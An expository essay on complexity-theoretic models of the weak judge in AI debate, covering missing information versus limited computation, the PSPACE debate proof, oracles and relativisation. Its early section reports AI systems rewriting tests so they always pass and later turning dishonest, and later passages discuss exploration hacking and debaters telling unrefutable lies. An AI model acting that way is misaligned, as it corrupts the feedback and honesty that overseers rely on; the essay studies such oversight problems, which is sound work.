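# Complexity-Theoretic Models of the Judge in AI Debate: Limited Computation and Missing Information

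## Lacking computation and lacking information

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a human judge, weaker than either of them, decides which one to believe. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method and described the judge in terms of computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Later theorists used the same terms in their theorems about what a weak judge can learn from strong and possibly dishonest debaters. A judge in these theorems may be weak because it has all the facts but cannot work out what follows from them, or because it does not have the facts.

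Weak judges are needed because developers train AI systems largely by feedback. A computer can supply the feedback when a task has a numerical answer or a program has test cases, but much other work has no automatic check. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science, where even an expert would struggle to judge the many small decisions. Poor feedback is also harmful. In slightly misconfigured programming exercises, AI systems have edited the tests so that they always pass, and some of those systems went on to act dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

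Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe the general problem, scalable oversight, as whether a bounded overseer with substantially fewer resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system. Irving and colleagues arrive at this problem by starting with tasks that a person can demonstrate. They then consider tasks that a person cannot perform but can recognise when a machine does them well, such as a robot's backflip. Finally, they consider tasks where a person cannot even recognise success. For example, only a player about as strong as AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, can tell whether one of its moves is good from the move alone.

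### Two judges and 1,024 numbers

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, are given a list of 1,024 whole numbers. Alice claims that the numbers add up to 50,000, and Bob disputes this.

Judge A can read any entry in the list but can perform only one addition of two numbers. Judge B can do any amount of addition instantly but cannot see the list. B knows the claim and the list's length, 1,024 entries, and hears what the debaters say.

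A has the list, which determines the total, so its only obstacle is the 1,023 additions needed to find it. B can't determine the total because it doesn't see the list. If one entry in a list that adds up to 50,000 is raised by 1, the new list adds up to 50,001, but B can't tell the two lists apart.

Let *w* be a possible state of the world, *v*(*w*) everything the judge can see in that state without taking a debater's word for it, and *f*(*w*) the correct answer. A judge has *missing information* if there are two possible states *w* and *w*′ with *v*(*w*) = *v*(*w*′) and *f*(*w*) ≠ *f*(*w*′). If no such pair exists, the correct answer is some function *g* of what the judge sees. A judge has *limited computation* if *g* exists but computing it takes more steps than the judge can perform. For A, *g* is the sum of the list, while for B no *g* exists.

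If B knows that every entry is 7, only one list is possible, and its total is 7,168. If B knows only that every entry is between 0 and 9, B cannot tell whether the total is 5,000 but can tell that it is below 10,000, because it cannot exceed 9,216. Whether a judge lacks computation or information therefore depends on the question as well as the judge.

Unlimited thinking time would fix A's lack of computation but not B's lack of information. A could find the total without help after another 1,022 additions, whereas B can already do unlimited addition and would still have to go and look for the missing information. Philosophers discuss A's condition as the problem of logical omniscience: formal theories of knowledge tend to imply that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, which is plainly false of people. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care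 About Computational Complexity*, describes the challenge as explaining how people learn new things without leaving their armchairs, as A would by finishing the sum.

Debate can reduce the dispute to a step that A can check. Irving and colleagues show this for counting prime numbers, and the same repeated halving works for the list. Alice states the sum of the first 512 entries and the sum of the last 512. If these two figures do not add up to her total, Bob says so, and A uses the one available addition to check. If they do add up but the total is false, at least one of the figures must be false, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half into two groups of 256 and states their sums, and so on. After ten splits, one entry is in dispute, and A reads it off the list. An honest Bob can therefore defeat any false total. An honest Alice can defend a true one, because A's check will confirm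 whichever addition or entry Bob challenges.

After the same ten splits, Alice says that entry 17 is 40, Bob says that it is 39, and B cannot look at the entry, so B is no closer to knowing who is right. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. No rules of debate can guarantee that B reaches the right verdict on such a question.

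Real judges often lack both computation and information. One of the unwritten rules in Li and colleagues' research project is that the agent should not compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. A reviewer with the paper, the data and the code may lack the time to trace the analysis, which is limited computation. The reviewer also lacks information if the agent ran hundreds of comparisons and deleted them, because the paper, data and code look the same as if it had run only one, and more time would not recover the deleted runs.

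Experimenters draw a similar distinction, though less sharply. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which debaters had a source text that the judge could not see. In those experiments, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. Without such a text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In the paper's own experiments, the debaters' only advantage was greater ability, as they had no private text. Many of the human judges nonetheless had missing information by the definition above, because the questions covered subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft, which nobody can work out by thought alone. Debate still raised their average accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, with debaters that had not been trained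 to win. The theorems about debate use a stricter standard, which requires the judge to reach the right verdict with high probability whatever the dishonest debater does.

### The vocabulary of proofs and provers

Complexity theorists count the steps of a computation against *n*, the length of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Adding up a list of numbers takes polynomial time. Another task is to decide whether some selection from a list adds up to a given target. If the list has 1,024 numbers, each hundreds of digits long, the obvious method is to try every selection, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ of them, a 309-digit number. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for all such lists. Aaronson compares gaps of this size to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible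 400-page book.

These terms describe how work grows over an endless family of problems, so strictly speaking they do not apply to any single list. Aaronson concedes this and that results about growth could in principle mislead about problems of ordinary size, but he replies that in experience they rarely do. Judge A is also much weaker than a polynomial-time judge, who could add up all 1,024 numbers. In the example, A's one addition represents everything a polynomial-time judge can do, and the full sum represents a task that such a judge cannot do.

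*NP* is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, even if they are hard to find. The selection problem is in NP because anyone given the right selection can add it up. Aaronson borrows a smaller example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few can name the prime factors of 1591 when asked. The gap between checking and finding is small for a four-digit number, since someone trying the primes in order reaches 37 on the twelfth attempt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives a much harder example, numbers of about 400 digits that anyone can write down but nobody is likely to factor with existing machines and methods.

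*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One such problem is counting how many selections from the list add up to the target. The machine goes through the selections one by one and stores only the current selection, its sum and a running tally. Beyond the list itself, it needs only a few thousand bits of memory, although it has to check 2¹⁰²⁴ selections. *Verification in ML* (Kolli and Anand, 2026), notes from a lecture by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, explains that such a machine reuses its space. Irving and colleagues showed that debate with a polynomial-time judge can solve any problem in PSPACE.

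A *prover* is a powerful but untrusted party, and a *verifier* is a party of limited power who decides whether to accept the prover's claim. In debate, the debaters are the provers and the judge is the verifier. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier questions the prover, usually making some random choices, instead of only reading a proof. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, illustrate this with Marla, who claims that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur tosses a coin to decide which drink goes on the left and pours them into two unmarked cups. Marla then tells him which is which. They do this 50 times. Arthur does not need to taste any difference himself, because Marla would have only about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of getting all 50 rounds right by guessing.

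Such a procedure should have two properties. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when the prover is honest, so Marla passes if she really can taste the difference. *Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with low probability, whatever the prover does. Arora and Barak set the two thresholds at 2/3 and 1/3, but the exact figures hardly matter because the verifier can make the chance of error as small as desired by repeating the procedure and taking the majority verdict. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) carries both properties over to debate. An honest debater who defends a true claim or attacks a false one must win with high probability against every opponent, including one with unlimited computing power.

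Soundness can be weak when a verifier works alone. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule must meet *J* requirements and the organiser checks one at random, the check will catch a schedule with a conflict with probability at least 1/*J*. If Alice wrote out all 1,023 additions behind her total and got one wrong, checking one at random would catch the error about once in a thousand tries. Bob, who can do the arithmetic, can point to the faulty line.

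An *oracle* is a black box that answers a query in one step, and no party can inspect how it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use one to represent human judgment. For example, a debater or the judge might ask it whether a passage from a contract is ambiguous and receive a yes or a no. They also use the oracle to represent other outside feedback, such as search results and camera readings. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as this kind of black box.

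An oracle can make up for either deficit, so it is easy to lose track of which one a theorem is about. If B could query an oracle for the entry at any position, B would have the total after 1,024 queries, and the oracle would have supplied information. If A could give the list to an oracle that returns sums, the oracle would have supplied computation. The two cases differ in whether the oracle's answers depend on anything the judge cannot already see.

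An *advice string* is trusted extra input that may depend on the length of the problem but not on the particular problem. For example, a printed table of the four-digit primes can be used for every question about whether a four-digit number is prime, while five-digit numbers have their own table. Theorists usually limit the string to polynomial length, so it can't list the answer to every possible input once inputs grow long. The suffix "/poly" marks such advice, as in the class PSPACE/poly. Advice that depends only on length cannot give B the total, because B's two lists have the same length and so come with the same string.

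### What to ask of a model

The formal models of the judge differ in three respects, the first of which is what the judge sees. The judge in Irving and colleagues' theorem sees the whole question and the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier who may look at any part of the question and the transcript but must decide after reading very few bits. The number of bits grows only as fast as the logarithm of *n* (the base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10). B may not look at anything, however much reading time B has.

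The second is what the judge can compute, which ranges from A's single addition, through polynomial time, to unlimited computation. Holland and colleagues observe that work on debate has mostly studied differences in computational resources.

The third is which questions the judge must answer correctly for the theorem to hold. A must read an entry and add two numbers without error, and everything Alice and Bob do depends on that. This requirement can be easy to overlook when an oracle represents human judgment. A person checking a long argument line by line can make mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate use the human's judgments to define what is correct, so the human cannot be wrong within the model.

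## Debate before a polynomial-time judge who sees the whole problem

In Irving and colleagues' debate game, both debaters first state an answer and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither benefits from letting a false statement pass.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A complete comparison would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, including the beaches, the weather and the other islands, but the debate follows only one branch. The debate method depends on lying in this game being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim about any particular setting.

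For their theorem, they replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, *H*, which takes the question and the debate and outputs one bit indicating the winner. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The idea of unbounded provers arguing before a polynomial-time verifier predates AI debate. Li and colleagues trace it to a 1981 paper by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines, a kind of abstract computer.

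### What each extra statement adds

Given a list of numbers and a target, *H* can check without debaters whether the whole list adds up to the target, since this only requires adding the numbers and comparing totals. The questions *H* can answer alone make up the class P, the problems solvable in polynomial time.

Alice now makes one statement, naming a selection from the list that she says hits the target. *H* adds up her selection. If *q* is the question and *x* is her statement, the correct answer is yes exactly when ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1, where ∃ means "there exists". Questions of this form make up the class NP, which is the limit of direct judging. This setup corresponds to ordinary training by feedback, in which a system proposes something and a person checks it.

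With two statements, the debaters can settle a harder kind of question. Alice selects numbers from the first half of the list, Bob then selects numbers from the second half, and Bob wins if the combined total hits the target. The question is whether Alice can make a selection that leaves Bob no way to win. With 1,024 numbers, confirming that a selection does this means ruling out 2⁵¹² possible replies, and *H* can check only the one Bob gives. But if Bob always finds a winning reply when one exists, his failure shows that none exists. The formula is now ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, where ∀ means "for all". Questions of this form make up Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

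Each further statement adds a quantifier (∃ or ∀) and moves the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, so a debate with a fixed number *n* of statements reaches ΣₙP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE. Theorists widely believe that each of these classes contains problems that the ones below it do not.

### The proof

The proof uses *quantified Boolean formulas*. A Boolean formula combines variables that are either true or false using "and", "or" and "not". A quantified one begins with a ∃ or a ∀ for each variable, for example:

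∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* : (*x* or *y*) and (*y* or *z*) and (not *y* or not *z*)

Alice claims the formula is true and Bob claims it is false. They go through the variables from left to right, with Alice choosing the value of each ∃ variable and Bob the value of each ∀ variable. The judge then evaluates the formula with these values, which takes polynomial time.

In this example Alice sets *x* to true, which makes the first bracket true. Bob picks a value for *y*, and Alice gives *z* the opposite value, which makes the other two brackets true, so she wins whatever Bob does. If the formula began ∃*x* ∃*z* ∀*y* instead, Alice would have to choose *z* before Bob chose *y*. Bob would win by copying her value, which would make one of the last two brackets false, so the reordered formula is false.

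The debater who is right can always force a win, whatever the length of the formula. Once every variable has a value, the judge can calculate whether the formula is true, so the debater who is right wins. Suppose that debater can force a win with *k* variables left, and consider a formula with *k* + 1. Choosing a value for its first variable leaves one of two formulas with *k* variables.

- If the first variable has a ∃, the formula is true when at least one of the shorter formulas is true. Alice chooses, so she moves to a true one if she can. If both are false, she has to hand Bob a false formula with *k* variables, and he wins from there.
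- If the first variable has a ∀, the formula is true only when both shorter formulas are true. Bob chooses, so he moves to a false one if he can. If both are true, Alice wins from there.

So the claim holds for *k* + 1 variables as well, and by repetition for any number.

It remains to turn any problem in PSPACE into such a formula. Irving and colleagues take this step from a textbook, but it has a natural reading as a debate. Imagine a machine whose entire state, memory included, fits in 1,000 bits. It has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and if it ever returned to an earlier one it would loop forever, so any run that finishes does so in fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a 302-digit number. Alice claims that the machine ends by answering yes. (If it finishes early, let it sit still until step 2¹⁰⁰⁰.)

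1. Alice states what all 1,000 bits are at the halfway point.
2. If her claim is false, the machine either does not get from its starting state to her midpoint in the first half of the steps, or does not get from her midpoint to the final state in the second half. Bob picks the half he disputes.
3. Alice states the midpoint of that half, Bob picks again, and so on for 1,000 rounds.
4. A single step of the machine is now in dispute, and the judge checks it against the machine's rules.

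The bits that Alice states are ∃ variables, and Bob's choices are ∀ variables. There are about a million variables in all, which is polynomial in the size of the machine's memory. Bob's choices also keep the formula short, because the debaters pursue only the half he picks in each round. Writing out both halves would double the formula's length every round.

This completes the proof that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. It cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible debates one at a time and determine who wins with best play. In their paper on the judge's reading time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat polynomial-length debate with a polynomial-time judge as equal to PSPACE.

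### Ten halvings

The dispute over the 1,024 numbers before Judge A is a small version of the same game. Suppose the true total is 49,999, entry 17 is 39, and Alice claims a total of 50,000. As before, she has to misstate the sum of at least one half. Say she adds the extra 1 to the first half, and at each later halving to the half that contains entry 17. Bob follows the error through entries 1–512, 1–256, 1–128, 1–64, 1–32, 17–32, 17–24, 17–20 and 17–18. The tenth halving leaves only entry 17. Alice says it is 40, but Judge A reads the entry and sees that it is 39.

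By then Alice has stated twenty figures, and Bob's ten choices have picked out one of 1,024 possible paths. Her figures correspond to the ∃ variables and his choices to the ∀ variables.

When a list is written out, debate only saves a polynomial-time judge some work. The theorem matters for lists that are too long to write out but are completely determined by a short rule. For example, to count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, let entry *i* be 1 if *i* is prime and 0 otherwise. The question specifies the whole list by stating this rule. After 1,000 halvings, the judge tests one number for primality, which takes polynomial time.

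### What the judge must supply

Judge A reads only one entry, but Bob decides which one, so A needs access to all of them. The formal definition in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on doubly-efficient debate therefore gives the same input to both debaters and the judge. Irving and colleagues do consider questions about inputs too large for a person to take in, such as an image of ten billion pixels. They let the debaters reveal small parts of the input, provided that the debaters cannot lie about the parts they reveal.

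The judge must also judge the final position correctly. Irving and colleagues list this among the simplifications of their theory, in which judges are limited but never make mistakes. The theorem also allows a different *H* for each problem. The prime-counting judge knows that two halves must add up to the whole, that an unchallenged figure is accepted, and that the last number decides the debate. A person told to reward the debater who said the most useful true thing has no such rules to apply.

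A perfect check of the final position is not enough on its own. Suppose Alice claims 50,000 again, the debate arrives at entry 17, and A finds that the entry matches Alice's figure. A has confirmed one entry out of 1,024. This supports Alice's total only if Bob would have led the debate to a false figure had there been one. A careless Bob who followed the wrong branch would have produced the same transcript.

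The judge therefore needs grounds to believe that the debaters played optimally. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger makes this condition explicit in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post that extends the 2018 analysis to several other proposals for training AI systems. He defines a proposal as reaching a complexity class if a person who *knew* that the model was optimal would trust its answers to every problem in the class, even if the person could not verify them. Hubinger points out that if the judge assumes nothing about how well the debaters play, debate reaches only NP, because the transcript must then be a complete proof by itself.

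Only the debater who is right has to play perfectly, since a winning strategy works against every opponent, but the judge does not know which debater that is. Irving and colleagues note that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. They suggest using the same network for both debaters, which would make them equally capable but would not make them optimal.

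Optimal play can require an infeasible amount of computation. To pick the false half of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, Bob has to know the machine's state at step 2⁹⁹⁹, and in general he may have to run the machine that far to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption of unbounded debaters too strong. A commenter on Hubinger's post cited this difficulty as a reason not to rely on such theorems. Optimal debaters would solve problems outside P, and the commenter argued that nobody can build a machine that does this, at least at any useful scale. Because the arguments that debate is safe assume optimal debaters, the commenter concluded that they do not establish the safety of any system people could train.

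One reply in the same discussion is that most of this is right, so debate needs guarantees that hold away from the optimum. Another is that it is still worth knowing what would happen at the optimum, just as engineers trust a learning algorithm more if it provably converges under ideal conditions, even though those conditions never hold. The second reply is a reason to prefer debate to a method with no such theorem, but not a reason for a judge to believe a particular verdict. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near the optimum would sometimes miss arguments but would not try to mislead, and admitted that this was "far from a solid argument".

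*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out the evidence needed to close the gap. A developer would have to show that efficient models capable of near-optimal play exist, that training has converged, and that it has converged near the best play overall rather than at a worse local optimum. Diminishing returns from further training would be evidence of convergence. To show that training has converged in the right place, the developer would have to rule out *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would have rewarded. The sketch calls the lack of a robust way to do this a major gap.

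Later protocols require less computing power from the debaters. In a protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, an honest debater with limited computing power has a strategy that wins with high probability against any opponent, but only on problems that break down into parts in a suitably stable way.

### Limited computation only

In complexity theory, a yes-or-no problem is the set of inputs for which the answer is yes, so the input fixes the answer. The judge in the 2018 theorem has the whole input and therefore has no missing information. Given enough time, this judge could dismiss the debaters, run *H* on every possible debate and find the answer alone. The theorem does not show that debate would help Judge B, who cannot see the list.

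The experiment in the same 2018 paper, however, gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues wanted to test debaters more capable than the judge, but the AI systems of the time were mostly weaker than people, so they used an advantage in information as a substitute for an advantage in reasoning. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. One debater argued for the correct digit, and the other had to commit in advance to a wrong one. With six pixels revealed, the judge picked the right digit 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent when the six pixels were random. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2 and 48.2 percent.

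These are large gains for a judge with missing information, but the debaters chose only which pixels the judge saw, and the rules guaranteed that every revealed pixel was genuine. The experiment therefore did not test whether a judge can follow a long computation, and the PSPACE theorem does not explain its result.

Randomness can turn a problem of limited computation into one of missing information. Suppose that Alice and Bob debate the outcome of a simulation with random noise at every step, so that the starting conditions do not determine the outcome. Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible on its own but the final outcome is extremely improbable, and Bob then has no false step to point to. Irving and colleagues observe that the theorem applies again if the question includes the random draws, because the question then determines the outcome. They doubt, though, that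 practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially when the simulated process is chaotic.

### Are people polynomial-time algorithms?

Hubinger's post assumes a human who can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing beyond it. Another commenter objected that real people fit neither half of this description. Deciding whether some choice of values makes a Boolean formula true is one of the hardest problems in NP, yet a person can do it by hand for a formula with fewer than ten brackets. Multiplying a trillion numbers together is in P, but nobody can do it, because at one multiplication a second it would take more than 31,000 years, even if the product stayed short. Complexity classes describe how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, whereas people have a fixed amount of time and attention.

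Irving and colleagues had already called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and did not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They concluded that, in principle, debate could be limited only by the strength of the AI systems and the ability to train them, and not by the judge's feedback. Hubinger likewise described his proofs as something like analogies, useful for comparing how powerful different proposals are in theory. The commenter who raised the objection found the analogy more convincing for debate than for the other proposals, because the proof for debate works by narrowing a disagreement, which is also the reason to expect honesty to win in practice.

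The reply deals with the ten-bracket formula, since small cases don't show how the work grows with the size of the problem. Debate handles that growth well. Going from primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to primes below 2²⁰⁰⁰ squares the number of candidates but only doubles the number of rounds. The trillion multiplications are a more serious problem. A polynomial-time judge can evaluate a formula with a million variables, but a theorem that relies on this may be of no use to a person. The analogy still holds in the list example because the last step is tiny, so the halving works even for Judge A, which is far weaker than a polynomial-time algorithm.

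For a human judge, the size of the final step matters more than the complexity class. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. After many exchanges, the debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies only that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who does not know what a functor is can still see that she is wrong. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they left it to experiments to determine whether people are good at checking inferences when they do not understand the terms.

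## Why proofs by a single prover fail when human judgment is an oracle

Complexity theorists have known since about 1990 that a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover, even a dishonest one. This theorem is called IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. It would make Bob, the second debater, unnecessary, but its proof fails when the judge's work includes asking a person for an opinion.

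Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that classical results of this kind assume a computation with a precise mathematical description, such as a program. They contrast this with checking a long legal contract, where human judgment decides whether each passage is correct. A lawyer can answer questions about a passage, but nobody can write the lawyer's judgment as a circuit or a Boolean formula, so theorists treat the lawyer as an oracle. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, also treat a physician's opinion of a medical record and a laboratory test of a new drug as oracles.

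A theorem *relativises* if it still holds when every party, including the judge, can query the same oracle, whatever answers that oracle gives. The theorem that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE relativises, but IP = PSPACE does not.

### A random number in place of Bob

In the halving debate over a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the judge could replace Bob's choices with coin tosses. If Alice's claim is false, the coin picks a false half with probability at least 1/2. Over 1,000 rounds, the judge's chance of tracing the error to a single step could be as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

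*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor et al., 1992) shows that this coin-tossing procedure works with any oracle if the judge need only accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, by however small a margin. But the judge would need something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ repetitions to tell true claims from false ones.

The proof of IP = PSPACE uses polynomials to make a lie much easier to hit at random. Suppose the question is how many of the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1 satisfy the formula (*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or not *y*). The answer is 2, because exactly one of the variables has to be 1. The judge replaces "not *a*" with 1 − *a*, "*a* and *b*" with *ab*, and "*a* or *b*" with 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The formula becomes

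*P*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)) · (1 − *xy*)

This polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, but it also has a value when *x* and *y* are numbers other than 0 and 1. We do the arithmetic in a *finite field*, here the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Suppose Alice claims that the count is 3.

1. The judge asks for *P*(*x*, 0) + *P*(*x*, 1) as a polynomial in *x*. The true one is the constant 1. Alice needs values at 0 and 1 that add up to 3, so she sends, say, 1 + *x*.
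2. The judge picks a random number from the field, say 17. Alice's polynomial gives 18 there, so she now has to defend the claim that *P*(17, 0) + *P*(17, 1) is 18, when it is really 1.
3. The judge asks for *P*(17, *y*) as a polynomial in *y*. Alice has to lie again to reach 18. The judge picks another random number, say 52.
4. The judge calculates *P*(17, 52), which is 20 in this field, and compares it with the value of Alice's polynomial at 52.

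Alice avoids detection only if one of her false polynomials agrees with the true one at the number the judge picks. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at most at two points, so her chance is at most 2 in 101 per round, and a larger field makes it negligible. A similar method works for quantified formulas. It treats ∀ as multiplication and ∃ as the expression for "or", and uses an extra technique to keep the degrees low.

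We now replace the second bracket with a human judgment, *O*(*x*, *y*), which is 1 if the lawyer approves the passage labelled (*x*, *y*) and 0 otherwise. The four passages are labelled (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). In step 4, the judge needs the value of *O*(17, 52), but there is no passage with that label to show the lawyer.

Fitting a polynomial through the lawyer's four real answers defines a value, but calculating it requires all four answers, and with 100 variables it would require 2¹⁰⁰. Alice could supply the value, but the judge could not check it. If the lawyer were a known circuit, the judge could convert it into a polynomial along with the rest of the formula and plug in 17 and 52.

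### Flipping one answer

Chang and colleagues showed that no other proof could have avoided this step, by finding a problem that no proof by a single prover can settle. The oracle can be pictured as a list of 2ⁿ entries, each set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss, and the problem is to decide whether the number of ones is odd. A machine with polynomial memory can go through the list and keep count, so the problem is in PSPACE relative to this oracle. But the judge only has time to look at a polynomial number of entries.

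If the list has 2¹⁰⁰ entries and the judge looks at a million of them, there is an entry that the judge looks at with probability below one in 10²⁴. Flipping that entry changes the correct answer, but Alice can send the same messages as before, and the judge will almost certainly see no difference. A judge who accepts the true claim about the original list with probability above 2/3 will therefore accept the false claim about the changed one almost as often. Chang and colleagues repeat the argument for longer and longer lists and conclude that, for an oracle chosen at random, IP is smaller than PSPACE with probability 1. They extend the result to several provers who cannot communicate with each other.

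A single prover also fails on simpler claims, such as the claim that no block in a collection consists entirely of ones. If the claim is false, Bob can refute it by naming a block of all ones, which the judge can look up. If it is true, Alice has no comparable evidence to show. The claim that a contract contains no unfair clause has the same form.

The judge is limited here by computation, even though the argument depends on an entry the judge has not seen. This is because the judge may look at any entry, and could look at them all with enough time.

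Debate avoids the problem because the debaters set each variable in turn to either 0 or 1. Any oracle call left in the final formula is then a real question that the judge can ask the lawyer, such as *O*(1, 0). The argument that the debater who is right can force a win doesn't depend on what the formula contains, so it needs no change. The halving argument also still works, because it ends at a single step of the machine, and if that step is an oracle query, the judge makes the query.

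### Must results relativise?

Chen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb proposed by the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The rule has no precise definition of a non-relativising result, and someone may yet find a useful exception, since methods that do not relativise are often more powerful. It also applies only when the judge relies on something like human judgment, because the polynomial method is available if ordinary code can do the checking. Chen and colleagues mention work on *self-proving models*, which are trained to prove their answers to a verifier in cases where such proofs already exist.

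Satisfying the rule does not guarantee relevance either. Giving everyone the same oracle models human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the AI systems' own intuition.

"The Random Oracle Hypothesis Is False" refutes the hypothesis that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds when there is no oracle. Its counterexample is IP = PSPACE, which is true without an oracle but false for almost all oracles. The paper concludes that random oracles are an unreliable guide to what holds without one. They may also be an unreliable guide to human judgment, because people's answers are not random. A lawyer who finds one clause ambiguous will probably say the same of a nearly identical clause. A single-prover protocol could in principle exploit such regularities, but somebody would first have to state them precisely.

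Requiring a result to relativise changes which provers the judge needs. The table includes NEXP and RE, two classes larger than PSPACE. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a machine can check in exponential time, and RE contains those for which a machine can confirm every "yes" answer if it runs for long enough.

| Problems to be solved | Without an oracle | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
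| PSPACE | One prover, possibly dishonest | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP | Two provers, possibly colluding, who cannot communicate | Two competing debaters, with cross-examination |
| RE | Two provers, possibly colluding, who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing debaters who can point to entries in a table of unlimited size |

The RE row is only of theoretical interest, since no computer has unlimited memory. In every row, the provers in the middle column may all be lying, while the results in the right-hand column depend on the debaters competing and on the one who is right playing well.

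### Spot checks instead of an opponent

Chen and colleagues want to remove that dependence. They object that debate requires two AI systems with proper incentives and equal abilities, and they are particularly worried by the requirement that one of them be truthful. They therefore look for a single-prover protocol that relativises.

They acknowledge that no such protocol can handle every computation, and credit this result to *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024), where ROM stands for "random oracle model". Suppose a contract has 1,024 passages and is acceptable only if the lawyer approves every one. Alice says it is acceptable, but the lawyer would reject one passage. If the judge asks the lawyer about 100 passages at random, the chance of finding the bad one is just under 10 percent. The judge would have to ask about 683 passages to raise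 that chance to two in three. With Bob, the judge needs to ask about only one, because Bob names the bad passage.

Barbara and colleagues prove that this obstacle is general. For some computations of *t* steps, the judge must make a number of queries proportional to *t*, which saves little over running the computation. Their cheating prover acts like an honest one, except that it flips one of the oracle's answers. This takes hardly any more computing power than being honest, so the result holds even if all provers have limited computing power. Questioning the prover at length does not help either.

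Chen and colleagues avoid this failure by restricting the computation. They call a computation *ε-robust* if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. Suppose a verdict depends on 10,000 answers from the lawyer and ε is 1 percent. If Alice's verdict is false, any list of answers that leads to it must contain more than 100 wrong ones. The judge picks 200 entries at random from Alice's list and asks the lawyer the same questions. The chance that all 200 entries are correct is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

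The judge needs on the order of 1/ε checks, regardless of the size of the job, so 200 would also be enough for ten million answers. At ε = 1 percent, 1/ε is 100 checks before constants, and reducing the chance of error to one in a million takes about 1,400.

Alice must fix her list before she learns which entries the judge will check, but the list is too long for the judge to read. In the simplest protocol, she sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list, which later lets her reveal any entry and prove that it was there. She then proves that the list leads to her verdict. This part of the computation reads the answers from the list instead of calling the oracle, so standard methods apply. Finally, she reveals the 2/ε entries that the judge selects. The protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could find two lists with the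 same fingerprint.

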